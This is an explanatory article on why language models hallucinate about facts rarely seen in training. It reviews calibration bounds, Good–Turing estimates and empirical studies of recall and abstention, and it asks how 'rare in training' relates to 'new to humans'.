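# Hallucination on rarely seen training facts, and how far rare facts overlap with what is new to humans

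## What "rare" and "new" mean for a language model and for people

A large language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text and writes by predicting one word after another. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Much of what they write is true, but some of it is fluent, confident and false. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations. They are most common on facts that the model's training text hardly mentions, such as a minor official's birthday.

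New discoveries are also missing from the training text, since nobody had made them when it was written. A model's errors and any new findings it produces may therefore both involve subjects that the text barely covers, and a reader has to work out whether an unfamiliar claim is an error or a finding. How much rarity helps with this depends on how far "rare in the training text" coincides with "new to humans". These are different properties, though they are easy to confuse.

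### Learning from text

Training starts with a very large body of text: books, web pages, program code. This is the training data. (The term does not cover the later stages, in which developers teach the model to answer questions and follow instructions.) At each point in the text the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, or strictly to every next "token", which may be only a piece of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that the word which really came next gets a higher probability. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps, where the bar means "given":

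p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Perplexity measures how improbable a passage is under a language model. If the model gives each word a probability of 1 in 20, the passage's perplexity is 20. Perplexity is higher when the words are less probable.

In pretraining, a language model gets examples of fluent language with no labels marking statements as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) illustrates the consequence with a sentence about a named woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named deli last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but if a program composes the whole sentence from the same probabilities, the event it describes is almost certainly made up.

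That invented lunch is a hallucination, a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. In a real case, OpenAI staff asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data or the user's input, and it treats falsehood about the world as a separate problem, "factuality". In its example, someone in late 2024 asks a model whose training data stop in September 2023 about the latest Summer Olympics. The model answers Tokyo, although Paris has since held the Games. This answer is wrong but consistent with the training data, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination. The distinction is sensible for a developer who wants to know whether a fault lies in the model or in its data, but it is poorly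 suited to studying discovery. A true finding without support in the training data could count as a hallucination merely for being new, which would make hallucination and novelty overlap by definition.

A model can also decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know" when asked for a stranger's birthday. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the subject, calls this abstention and includes partial forms, such as saying "I can't answer the question" and then guessing. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would never hallucinate, but it would not be useful.

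Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a model assigns to things and how often those things occur. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for her other forecasts. This is a weak requirement, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average every morning is also calibrated. Kalai and Vempala apply the idea to statements. Among the pieces of information that a calibrated model generates with probability z, each appears on average in a fraction z of ordinary text. This definition compares the model's probabilities with how often people write something, rather than with whether it is true.

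### The long tail

A small fraction of facts appear in text constantly, and most appear rarely. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes this distribution as roughly a power law. In the simplest power law, the hundredth most common item appears a hundredth as often as the most common one, and the list continues far beyond that. The long tail is the part of the list where each fact or entity appears only a few times. A village councillor's birthday is a typical example.

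Badhe and colleagues concede that the field has no agreed definition, and their own is broad. It includes both a "New Tail" of events after the training data end and a "Forgotten Past" of history with little presence online. This breadth is useful for cataloguing a model's weak spots, but it mixes rarity in training text with obscurity among people. Last month's election result, for example, can belong to the New Tail even though every newspaper reported it.

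The rarest facts in the training data are singletons, which appear exactly once. (Some papers call them monofacts.) Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest as examples dates in obituaries that a newspaper prints once and details in the notes of town meetings. Kalai and Vempala give two reasons why some facts appear only once even in a copy of most of the web, where people repeat so much. Those who assemble training data try to remove duplicates, and in power-law distributions a constant share of items often appears exactly once, however large the collection grows.

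The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples. If 200,000 of a million examples are singletons, the rate is 0.2. The missing mass is the probability that the next statement from the same source is not in the training data. For someone who has read a thousand obituaries, it is the chance that the next one reports a death that none of the thousand reported. The two quantities are closely related, and a theorem of Kalai and Vempala uses the singleton rate to give a lower bound on how often a calibrated model hallucinates.

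All these counts measure how many times a fact is stated, whatever the wording. Two sentences that give the same person's birthday in different words count as two appearances of one fact.

### Facts with a rule behind them and facts without

The theorem applies only to arbitrary facts, and this restriction matters a great deal for discovery. Kalai and Vempala call a fact arbitrary when no rule predicts it, so one can learn it only by reading or observing it. Their tuna sandwich example is arbitrary, and so is a birthday. A systematic fact, such as their example 572 < 120523, follows from rules or from other facts.

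OpenAI illustrates this with photographs of pets. A program can learn to sort cats from dogs if it sees enough labelled pictures, because cats look like one another. But no number of pictures labelled with birthdays would teach it to predict an animal's birthday from a photograph.

A model can work out some facts that are missing from its training data but not others. Probably no one has ever written down which of two randomly chosen twelve-digit numbers is larger, yet a model that has learned the rule can answer correctly, and there is no statistical reason for it to fail. Kalai and Vempala remark that if it does fail, people tend to call the result an arithmetic error and may not think of it as a hallucination. If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, the model has no way to work it out, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

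Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that discoveries don't fit cleanly into either of Kalai and Vempala's categories, arbitrary facts and systematic facts. Scientists often reach discoveries by abduction, which means forming a hypothesis that the evidence makes plausible but doesn't settle. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues therefore reject the idea that a discovery is just a systematic fact nobody has worked out yet, which Kalai and Vempala could be read as implying. If that idea were right, the number of times anything appeared in training would hardly matter.

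This seems right for much of laboratory science. A chemist may have good reason to expect a compound to have some property, but someone still has to make the compound and test it. The argument is weaker for mathematics. Mathematicians often guess, but whether a theorem follows from the axioms doesn't depend on how someone found it. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that search and synthesise literature, calls this kind of result "deductive novelty", a conclusion that can be derived logically from known facts. It contrasts this with "generative novelty", a new combination or perspective that isn't guaranteed to follow from those facts.

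### New to one mind and new in history

"New" also needs a reference point. The standard distinction comes from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, whose *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) calls an idea psychologically novel if it is new to the person who had it, even if others had it earlier, and historically novel if no one has had it before. A child who works out something that has been in textbooks for years has had a psychologically novel idea. The computer programs of the 1980s that derived scientific generalisations from data, centuries after people first found them, in effect had psychologically novel ideas too.

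Historical novelty is much harder to establish, since it depends on what everyone has ever thought. Boden credits Shakespeare with a historically novel image in *Macbeth*, where sleep mends a frayed sleeve, provided he did not take it from an earlier writer such as Petrarch. In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), she defines a historically novel idea as one that no one else has had "so far as we know".

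A statement is new to the model if it is absent from the model's training data, even if people already know it. It is new to humans if nobody knew it and no record contained it before a person or program stated it. A wrong birthday for an obscure councillor is very probably a sentence that no one has ever written, and in that limited sense most hallucinations are original. The same problem arises with creativity in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a thing can be new but worthless, so many philosophers require value as well as novelty, and for factual statements the additional requirement is truth.

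Researchers who measure creativity in models have to compare the output with something, and they tend to choose a narrow reference point. *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a set of programming tests, scores a program's novelty by its distance from a baseline solution, without comparing it with everything programmers have ever written. It then multiplies the novelty score by a quality score, so an original program that fails to run scores zero.

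In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) ask "novel to whom?" and study only what is new to the model. They argue that historical novelty, or being new to humanity, is nearly impossible to check outside a narrow set of cases such as open conjectures in mathematics. They also think the distinction matters less as models absorb more information, because fewer ideas that people already have will then be new to a model.

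The first reason is hard to dispute. The second is an empirical claim that the paper asserts without measuring. The paper also scores how "new to the model" a response is by its distance from a reference set of other responses, not by whether it is absent from the training data. An idea could appear in the training data many times and still score as new if the reference responses happened not to include it.

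### The two scales side by side

The claim that "rare" and "new" converge is easier to examine using two separate scales: how often a statement occurs in a model's training data, and how well people know it. The examples below are illustrations and aren't based on actual counts. "Never" means never in the training data of a particular model.

| How well people know it | Never in the training data | Once or a few times | Thousands of times |
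|---|---|---|---|
| **Common knowledge** | The winner of a national election that took place after the training data end | A towel weighs more wet than dry | The capital of France is Paris |
| **Known to a few** | A fresh laboratory measurement that only the team has seen | A village councillor's birthday | The gene TP53 encodes the protein p53 |
| **Recorded but forgotten** | An entry in a parish register that no one has scanned | A theorem in an obscure old paper | A clause in a software licence that programmers copy and never read |
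| **Known to nobody** | A new theorem provable from textbook material; the reading an instrument will give tomorrow | A guess in an old letter that nobody has tested | A famous conjecture that nobody has proved or refuted |

Examples are easy to find even for the cells off the line from the top right to the bottom left, where all the examples would fall if the scales measured the same thing. Two of those in the bottom row need explaining, because a statement in the training data can hardly be unknown to everyone. It can, however, appear there as a guess. A conjecture may be on thousands of web pages without anyone knowing whether it is true, and a proof of it would be new to humans even though the statement was not.

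The left-hand column tests the claim by Albalak and colleagues. All its entries are new to the model, but only those in the bottom cell are new to humans. Collecting more text would shift some of the others, for example if someone scans the parish register or next year's model trains on this year's election. The laboratory measurement stays where it is until the team publishes it. In the middle column, the theorem in the old paper is not new to the model or to the historical record, but a working mathematician might well mistake it for a discovery.

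The bottom left cell contains two unknowns that have little else in common. The theorem is systematic, since everything needed to derive it is already in the textbooks and presumably in the training data. The instrument reading may depend on particulars that no text contains, in which case a model could predict it correctly only by luck.

The table also leaves out nearly all the false statements a model could make. The councillor has one true birthday and 364 false ones, and most of the false ones are also absent from the training data. Uzunoglu and colleagues start from the idea that discoveries and hallucinations are both among the statements a model has not seen. The survey *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) treats telling a real conceptual leap from a hallucination as a basic difficulty for AI systems that propose scientific hypotheses.

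A low probability from the model is an obvious clue that a statement may be false or new, but improbability is only one kind of surprise. Boden's essay for the National Humanities Center lists three kinds: a statistically unlikely event, such as an outsider winning the Derby; an idea that fits a familiar way of thinking, though one had never noticed the connection; and an idea that had seemed impossible. Perplexity is closest to the first kind, because it measures how improbable a string of words is given the training data. A wrong date, a forgotten theorem and a new theorem might all be similarly improbable. This leaves open whether a surprising statement's rarity in the training data shows that it is false, that it is new to humans, or neither, and the answer may differ between a birthday and a theorem.

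## How the number of mentions in training decides whether a model recalls a fact

Language models answer questions more accurately when the relevant facts appear often in their training data. This is hard to check because developers seldom publish their training data and one fact can appear in many wordings. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) checked it on models whose training data were public. Those models are now several generations old, and one of the paper's forecasts has not held up well. Its counting method is still worth understanding in detail, because most later claims about rare facts use it or a substitute that takes less work.

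### Counting documents

Kandpal and colleagues started from trivia questions with known answers, such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" (Florence). They used entity linking on the training data, because searching for one particular sentence would miss most statements of the fact. Entity linking software finds mentions of people, places and things in a text and matches each one to a database entry, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as the same man. They ran it over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks, and recorded which documents mentioned which entities.

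They then picked out the main entity in each question and the main entity in its answer, here Dante and Florence, and counted the documents that mention both. They grouped the questions by this count (1 to 10 documents, 10 to 100, and so on) and calculated the share of correct answers in each group.

The largest model in the study, BLOOM, had 176 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On a standard collection of trivia questions, it answered about 25% correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both entities and more than 55% when 10,000 did. Accuracy rose by about ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in documents. Smaller versions of BLOOM and a separate family of models with different training data showed the same upward trend. Singletons, the facts that appear exactly once, fall in the lowest group, which covers one to ten documents.

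A document can mention Dante and Florence without giving his birthplace. The researchers read one document counted as relevant for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question, while another 27% held some relevant information. A count of 30 documents may therefore include only about ten that state the fact. Counting documents that mention just one of the two entities predicted accuracy less well, and among questions with fewer than five documents mentioning both, those simpler counts had no correlation with accuracy. Recall of a rare fact therefore depends on how often the text connects its two parts, so a model may see few statements of an obscure fact even when it is about a very famous person.

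The evidence suggests that rare questions are not harder in themselves. They were difficult only for models that had to answer from memory. Human annotators who had the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, and so did models that were given the right paragraph.

Kandpal and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether more mentions cause better answers. They trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters on a public collection of web text. They then chose 100 questions from each group, deleted every document that counted as relevant to any of them (about 30% of the collection), and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. It had also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general, but that is unlikely to explain the large drop.

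The two models hardly differed on questions with few documents, because the first model already got most of them wrong. The experiment is therefore good evidence of causation for common facts but much weaker evidence for rare ones.

### Whether larger models solve the problem

To estimate how large a model would have to be, Kandpal and colleagues took questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted BLOOM's accuracy against the logarithm of its size. The points lay almost exactly on a straight line. Extending that line to human accuracy gave a model with more than 10¹⁸ parameters, millions of times larger than BLOOM. (The paper's introduction has a lower figure, 10¹⁵.)

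This forecast accounted only for differences in size between BLOOM and later models, which also differ in their data and training. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) provide a more recent estimate in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated system checked 8,913 references against bibliographic databases. Each reference received a quality score between 0 and 1 that combined the accuracy of its details with its relevance to the topic.

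For 16 models of known size, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the scores roughly followed this formula:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S + constant)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Going by these coefficients, a model ten times larger does equally well on a topic with roughly 1,600 times fewer works. Size and topic together account for about 60% of the variation in the scores, and size accounts for most of that 60%. Two models of the same size but with different training could still differ in quality by as much as 0.23.

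DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters, some 30 times as many, to score 0.90 on the second topic. That is still far fewer than the 10¹⁸ parameters forecast in 2023, so recall of rare facts no longer looks as far out of reach as it did then. The comparison is loose because the two forecasts concern different tasks, and the newer one also extrapolates beyond any model in the data.

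Larger models also recall less-cited papers. Among Llama 3.1's correct references, the median paper had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The smallest models in the study often did not recall anything specific. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Another small model, Qwen3 8B, listed an author called Smith under all 24 topics.

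### Popularity as a substitute for counting

Most developers keep their training data private, so researchers often use popularity as a stand-in for the number of mentions. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions made from facts in Wikidata, a public database. The questions are of 16 types, such as who directed a film or what someone's occupation is. PopQA measures a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

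The best model of the time, a version of GPT-3, answered about 35% of the questions correctly. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, it answered 19% correctly, and GPT-Neo, with 20 billion parameters, answered 16%. Some of those correct answers were probably guesses. A model can often infer a person's country from their name, and "red" is a reasonable guess when the question asks for a colour.

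Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models improved mainly on popular subjects and gained little on rare ones. Kandpal and colleagues, however, found that accuracy on their rare questions rose steadily with model size. The two groups defined rarity differently, which may explain part of the disagreement, but Smith and colleagues tested a larger range of models, and their results support Kandpal's finding. Mallen's and Kandpal's groups both found that accuracy on rare subjects rose sharply when a model could look up a relevant passage before answering, although Mallen and colleagues found that a misleading passage could make a large model worse on popular subjects.

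Citation counts, like page views, can be used to estimate how often a fact appears in training data, on the assumption that details of a much-cited paper appear on many web pages. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked the 100 references by hand. Fifteen were fully correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no real paper.

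Among the references to real papers, the logarithm of the citation count had a correlation of 0.75 with how closely the model's version matched the true record. Accuracy began to climb at around 90 citations, and above roughly 1,200 the model reproduced records almost word for word. Titles and first authors became accurate at lower citation counts than journal names and co-authors, which needed about 1,000 citations. The accuracy of the publication year was unrelated to citation count, so a single reference can contain a remembered title and an invented year. Niimi suggests that the model guessed the year from the period when the topic was most active.

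These thresholds are rough because they come from 100 references by one model. Citations are also a poor way to predict outright invention, because a paper that does not exist has none. Niimi's comparison of the more-cited and less-cited halves of the sample includes the 17 invented references, which fall in the less-cited half automatically and so account for some of the difference. The correlation of 0.75 avoids this problem, but it concerns only how badly the model garbled real papers.

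Comparing topics is a better way to study how models invent references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes work by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 28 to 29% of its references on less familiar mental disorders, such as body dysmorphic disorder, compared with 6% on major depression.

### What page views and citations miss

Page views and citations do not measure how often a name appears in a training set. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) compares page views with real counts, which is possible because the training data of the OLMo models are public. The counts come from searching 7.4 trillion tokens for the names of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products.

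Overall, the ranking by page views agreed well with the ranking by mentions, with a correlation of 0.76 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). But among the 1,000 entities with the fewest mentions, the average correlation was 0.10, and for people it was almost zero.

Some of this drop is a statistical effect. The sample contained only the 200 most mentioned and the 200 least mentioned entities of each type, which pushes the overall correlation up. Correlations also tend to shrink within a narrow range, and among the most mentioned entities the correlation was only 0.41. Even so, page views can separate famous entities from obscure ones but are almost useless for ranking the obscure ones. A researcher who has only page views cannot tell a person mentioned once in the training data from one mentioned fifty times.

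Oddly, the model's own popularity judgments matched the true counts somewhat better. When Mozafari and colleagues asked the larger OLMo model which of two rare entities was more popular, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.31 with those counts.

Counting an entity's entries in a database is not a much better way to estimate its mentions in training data than counting page views. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.29 between an entity's number of Wikidata entries and its mentions in OLMo's training data.

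Another problem is that most of these measures count entities, while a model recalls facts about entities. *LMEnt* (2025) counts the links to each entity in a training set of 3.6 billion tokens. About a million entities have exactly one link, and only 13,000 have more than a thousand. Each entity has many facts, so the tail of rare facts must be even longer than the tail of rare entities.

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes how often an entity appears under any name from how often it appears under the name used in the question. For example, a singer might appear in the training data very often under a stage name but almost never under their legal name.

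That study and the one by Kandpal and colleagues both leave out questions with a count of zero, because a zero may only mean that the linking software failed. This is sensible, but the curves therefore don't cover facts that are missing from the training data, which are the ones that matter most for discovery.

### Why a few mentions are often too few

Badhe and colleagues explain that training adjusts a model's parameters to fit a rare fact only a few times, and that later training on other text can undo these adjustments.

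Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much recall depends on the number of times a model encounters a fact. They invented biographies with random birth dates, home cities, universities and employers, so that no rule could predict any of the facts. Then they trained small models on the biographies and calculated how many bits of information each model must hold to answer as accurately as it did. Each birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits.

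A model could store about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit when each appeared 100 times. A birth date therefore takes up the capacity of roughly eight parameters at 1,000 appearances and sixteen at 100. These counts include different wordings of a fact and repeated passes over the same text. The models could use what they stored to answer questions, so they had learned more than strings of words.

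Uninformative text in the training data reduced the model's capacity for rare facts much more than for frequent ones. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven parts of uninformative text for each part of biography, capacity fell by a factor of 20 for facts that appeared 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 for facts that appeared 1,000 times. Much of the web is uninformative, so rare facts are probably at a greater disadvantage there than in an experiment without such text. Adding a marker to the start of every useful passage, much like the name of a reliable website, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

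These experiments show how much a model can store when it is near capacity. They do not establish the minimum number of times a model must encounter a fact to recall it, and 100 encounters is still far more than one.

A model can also fail to recall a fact because a similar fact is much more common in its training data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) named this effect knowledge overshadowing in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. In one of their later examples, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea answered Kim Jong Un, because the country's name influenced the answer more than the word "singer" did.

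Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, studied the effect with artificial data. They built pairs of prompts that shared most of their tokens but required different endings, and made one ending between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. After training models on these data, they recorded how often a model gave the common ending where the rare one was correct. They divided this by how often it gave the common ending correctly, and called the result the relative hallucination rate, R. It followed a simple law:

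R = α × log(P / P₀)

P is the ratio between the frequencies of the two facts, and α and P₀ are constants. Raising the ratio from 2 to 20 therefore adds as much to R as raising it from 10 to 100. All the training statements were true, so false text could not have caused the errors.

If the law carries over to ordinary facts, the number of mentions alone is not enough to predict recall. A model could recall a fact with 100 mentions when nothing competes with it, but get it wrong when a very similar fact has 10,000. Larger models showed more overshadowing in these experiments, which is compatible with the finding that larger models recall more. Zhang and colleagues built their pairs to compete, whereas most rare facts have no such close competitor, so a larger model can recall more of those facts while still confusing the pairs.

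In Niimi's sample, GPT-4.1 gave the right authors for a paper on generative adversarial networks, a method of producing images, but the title it gave seemed to blend several papers on the subject. The real paper had 19,612 citations, so rarity can hardly explain the error.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found a similar pattern on a larger scale. It separates errors that draw on the model's real associations with a subject from errors with no such basis. Errors based on real associations rose from 1% of answers about the least viewed subjects to 14% of answers about the most viewed, while baseless errors fell from 94% to 34%. Low popularity is therefore a good warning sign of baseless errors but a poor one of confusion between things the model has partly learned.

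### Stored facts that a model cannot recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research study, tested researchers' long-held assumption that a model that fails on a rare fact never learned it. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions and tasks about each fact.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers showed it the Wikipedia text leading up to the answer, typically about 100 words. The model then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. The fact counted as stored if the model succeeded at either task in more than half of the gradable attempts. To test recall, the researchers asked four questions without the passage. Two ran in the same direction as the Wikipedia text ("where did this band first play?") and two in reverse ("which band first played here?"). The model had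 to get all four right, again in more than half of the attempts.

They ran the recall test twice, once with an immediate answer and once after the model had written out some intermediate reasoning, which they call thinking. This gives five profiles for a fact:

| Profile | Stored? | Recalled immediately? | Recalled after reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
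| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34% of them without reasoning and 11 to 12% with it. In smaller models, the main problem was still that they hadn't stored the facts. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to store 23%.

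Calderon and colleagues compared the fifth of facts from the least viewed pages with the fifth from the most viewed. Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly as many of the rare facts (94.5%) as the popular ones (99.5%), but it could immediately recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

Some of the gap between storage and recall comes from their definitions, since the test for storage requires one success and the test for recall requires four. The passage may also contain clues, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess. Neither point explains why recall is so much worse for rare facts than for popular ones, since the tests were the same for both.

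The choice of Wikipedia is a more serious limit. Developers tend to favour it as training text, and many other websites copy it, so a fact from one of its least viewed pages may well appear many times in the training data. The finding probably does not extend to facts published only once, such as a birthday printed in a local newspaper.

Reasoning before answering helped most where immediate recall was worst. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of the rare facts by 20.1 percentage points and of the popular ones by 11.3. It also helped with reverse questions. Models often failed to produce the answer to a reverse question but could pick it out of a list, which suggests that they had stored the connection.

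Reasoning helps models recall facts such as where a band first played, even though there is nothing to work out. Calderon and colleagues think that it mostly helps the model reach what it has already stored. In the models built for reasoning, it recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were stored but not immediately available, and only 5 to 20% of those that were not stored. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a shorter account for Google Research, Calderon and Yona (2026) conclude that future gains in accuracy may come less from larger models and more from better access to what models already contain.

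This also makes discoveries harder to recognise. A model that cannot answer a question directly but finds the answer after a page of reasoning may appear to have derived something new when it has only recovered a sentence from its training data.

### Wrong answers and admitted ignorance

A model that cannot recall a fact can still abstain, so tests of obscure knowledge need to measure how often a model answers correctly and, when it doesn't, whether it abstains or gives a wrong answer.

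The best-known test of this kind is SimpleQA, which OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). OpenAI designed its 4,326 short questions to be hard for the models of the time, and GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50%. Some of the reference answers were wrong, so *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) offers a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, which models must answer without searching the web.

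Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, keep the two measurements apart. Their test has 6,000 specialist questions on law, health, software and other fields, and it instructs the model to answer only if it is confident. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions to which it gives a wrong answer, where it could have declined or given a partial answer. In symbols, with c correct, p partly correct, i incorrect and a unanswered:

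accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The figures below are from the test's launch in November 2025, and newer models have since replaced those tested. The middle column and the two approximate figures for Claude 4.1 Opus are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
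| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | about 49% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | about 39% | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 31% | about 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | about 22% | 26% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 gave the same number of correct answers, but GPT-5 gave noticeably more wrong ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave less than half as many correct answers as either, but also far fewer wrong ones, because it declined so often. Jackson and colleagues score each model by subtracting its wrong answers from its correct ones. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by refusing every question.

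These percentages are a poor guide to how models do on facts in general, because Jackson and colleagues first tried the questions on many models and used the results to keep the set difficult. They also did not count how often each fact appears in any training data, so a hard question in this test is not necessarily about a rare fact.

More recent results on scholarly references are better, though the task is easier in one way because the model can choose which papers to name. In the study by Smith and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 had average quality scores between 0.76 and 0.81, and DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 0.847. The prompt required ten references and allowed no commentary, so a model that knew only six relevant papers had to list fewer than ten or invent four. Scoring that gives credit for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know" also encourages guessing during training.

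## Why a calibrated model must state falsehoods about facts seen once

Scoring is only part of why models guess. Learning to predict text would lead a model to make up some facts even if nobody scored it and every sentence in its training data were true. Kalai and Vempala proved a lower bound on how often this happens, using a much older method of estimating how much a sample has missed.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

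Suppose someone collects ten statements of birthdays from newspapers. Four give Albert Einstein's birthday, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three give those of a councillor, a baker and a retired teacher. The missing mass is the chance that the next statement concerns someone not yet in the sample. The Good–Turing method estimates it by dividing the number of people who appear only once (singletons) by the number of statements, which here gives 3/10, or about 30%. Alan Turing devised the estimate, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

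The estimate works because a statement picked at random from the ten can be treated as the next one to arrive after the other nine. It concerns someone not mentioned in those nine only if it is a singleton, and the chance of that is 3 in 10. The estimate doesn't require knowing how many people exist or how often newspapers mention each of them. It runs slightly high because it describes a sample of nine, but Kalai and colleagues note that the average excess is at most 1/N for a sample of size N.

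Ten statements are far too few for a reliable estimate. With probability at least 95%, the estimate from N statements lies within 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / N) of the missing mass, where ln is the natural logarithm. For ten statements this margin is 1.7, which is useless because the missing mass always lies between 0 and 1. For a million statements it is about 0.005.

A larger collection still contains singletons. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) studies how their share of a sample shrinks as the sample grows, and predicts a slower decline for encyclopedia articles and stories than for program code. If ideas are distributed as unevenly as words, larger training sets will keep adding new ones that appear only once. Even if singletons remain a constant share of the distinct items, the singleton rate can fall, because its denominator counts every example, including repeats.

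### The original bound

Kalai and Vempala consider a model that generates statements without a prompt. They assume that each training document contains at most one arbitrary fact, that every document is true, and that documents are drawn independently from one unchanging source. Web data does not fit these assumptions, but the idealization is deliberate, because if a model must hallucinate even after training on perfect data, bad data cannot be the whole explanation.

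For any training method, the following holds with probability at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The hallucination rate is the probability that a statement the model generates is false. Miscalibration is the distance, from 0 to 1, between the model's probabilities and a second set of probabilities. The second set comes from grouping statements to which the model gives similar probabilities and spreading each group's true frequency evenly over its members.

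The ratio of facts to possible falsehoods is tiny for facts such as what a person ate for lunch on a given Tuesday, because only one of countless combinations of food and place is true. The factor of 300 comes from requiring 99% certainty. The term 7/√n, where n is the number of training documents, allows for error in the Good–Turing estimate.

If half of all posts about lunch appear exactly once, a calibrated model will make up about half of the lunches it describes. The bound applies separately to each kind of fact, so the same model could be reliable about capital cities.

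The proof concerns the probability that a calibrated model gives to statements absent from its training data. Suppose the missing mass is 0.3, meaning that such statements make up 30% of new text from the same source. They must then make up about 30% of the model's output too, because its probabilities match real frequencies for each group of statements. (A group may contain both seen and unseen statements, but the unseen ones are so numerous that this shifts very little probability.) Nearly all unseen statements are false, and the model has no way to separate out the true ones, so nearly all of that 30% is false. The missing mass can't be observed, so the proof uses Good–Turing to estimate it from the singleton rate, which can be counted. The step from "unseen" to "false" assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, an assumption that Uzunoglu and colleagues reject for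 science.

*Innovation* (2026) separates the conclusion that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from the conclusion that it does so at a rate close to the missing mass. The first follows whenever the missing mass exceeds a small error term. Both depend on the details of the assumptions. If unseen statements are equally likely to be true but may differ in how often people are expected to write them, the error term grows in proportion to the amount of training data, and with enough data the lower bound on the hallucination rate disappears.

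Nobody can raise the limit much in general, because Kalai and Vempala also describe a nearly calibrated model whose hallucination rate is no higher than the singleton rate. The model memorises every fact in the training data. It outputs a random unseen statement with probability equal to the singleton rate, and a random memorised fact otherwise. It would be useless as a writing assistant, but it shows that calibration alone does not require a higher hallucination rate.

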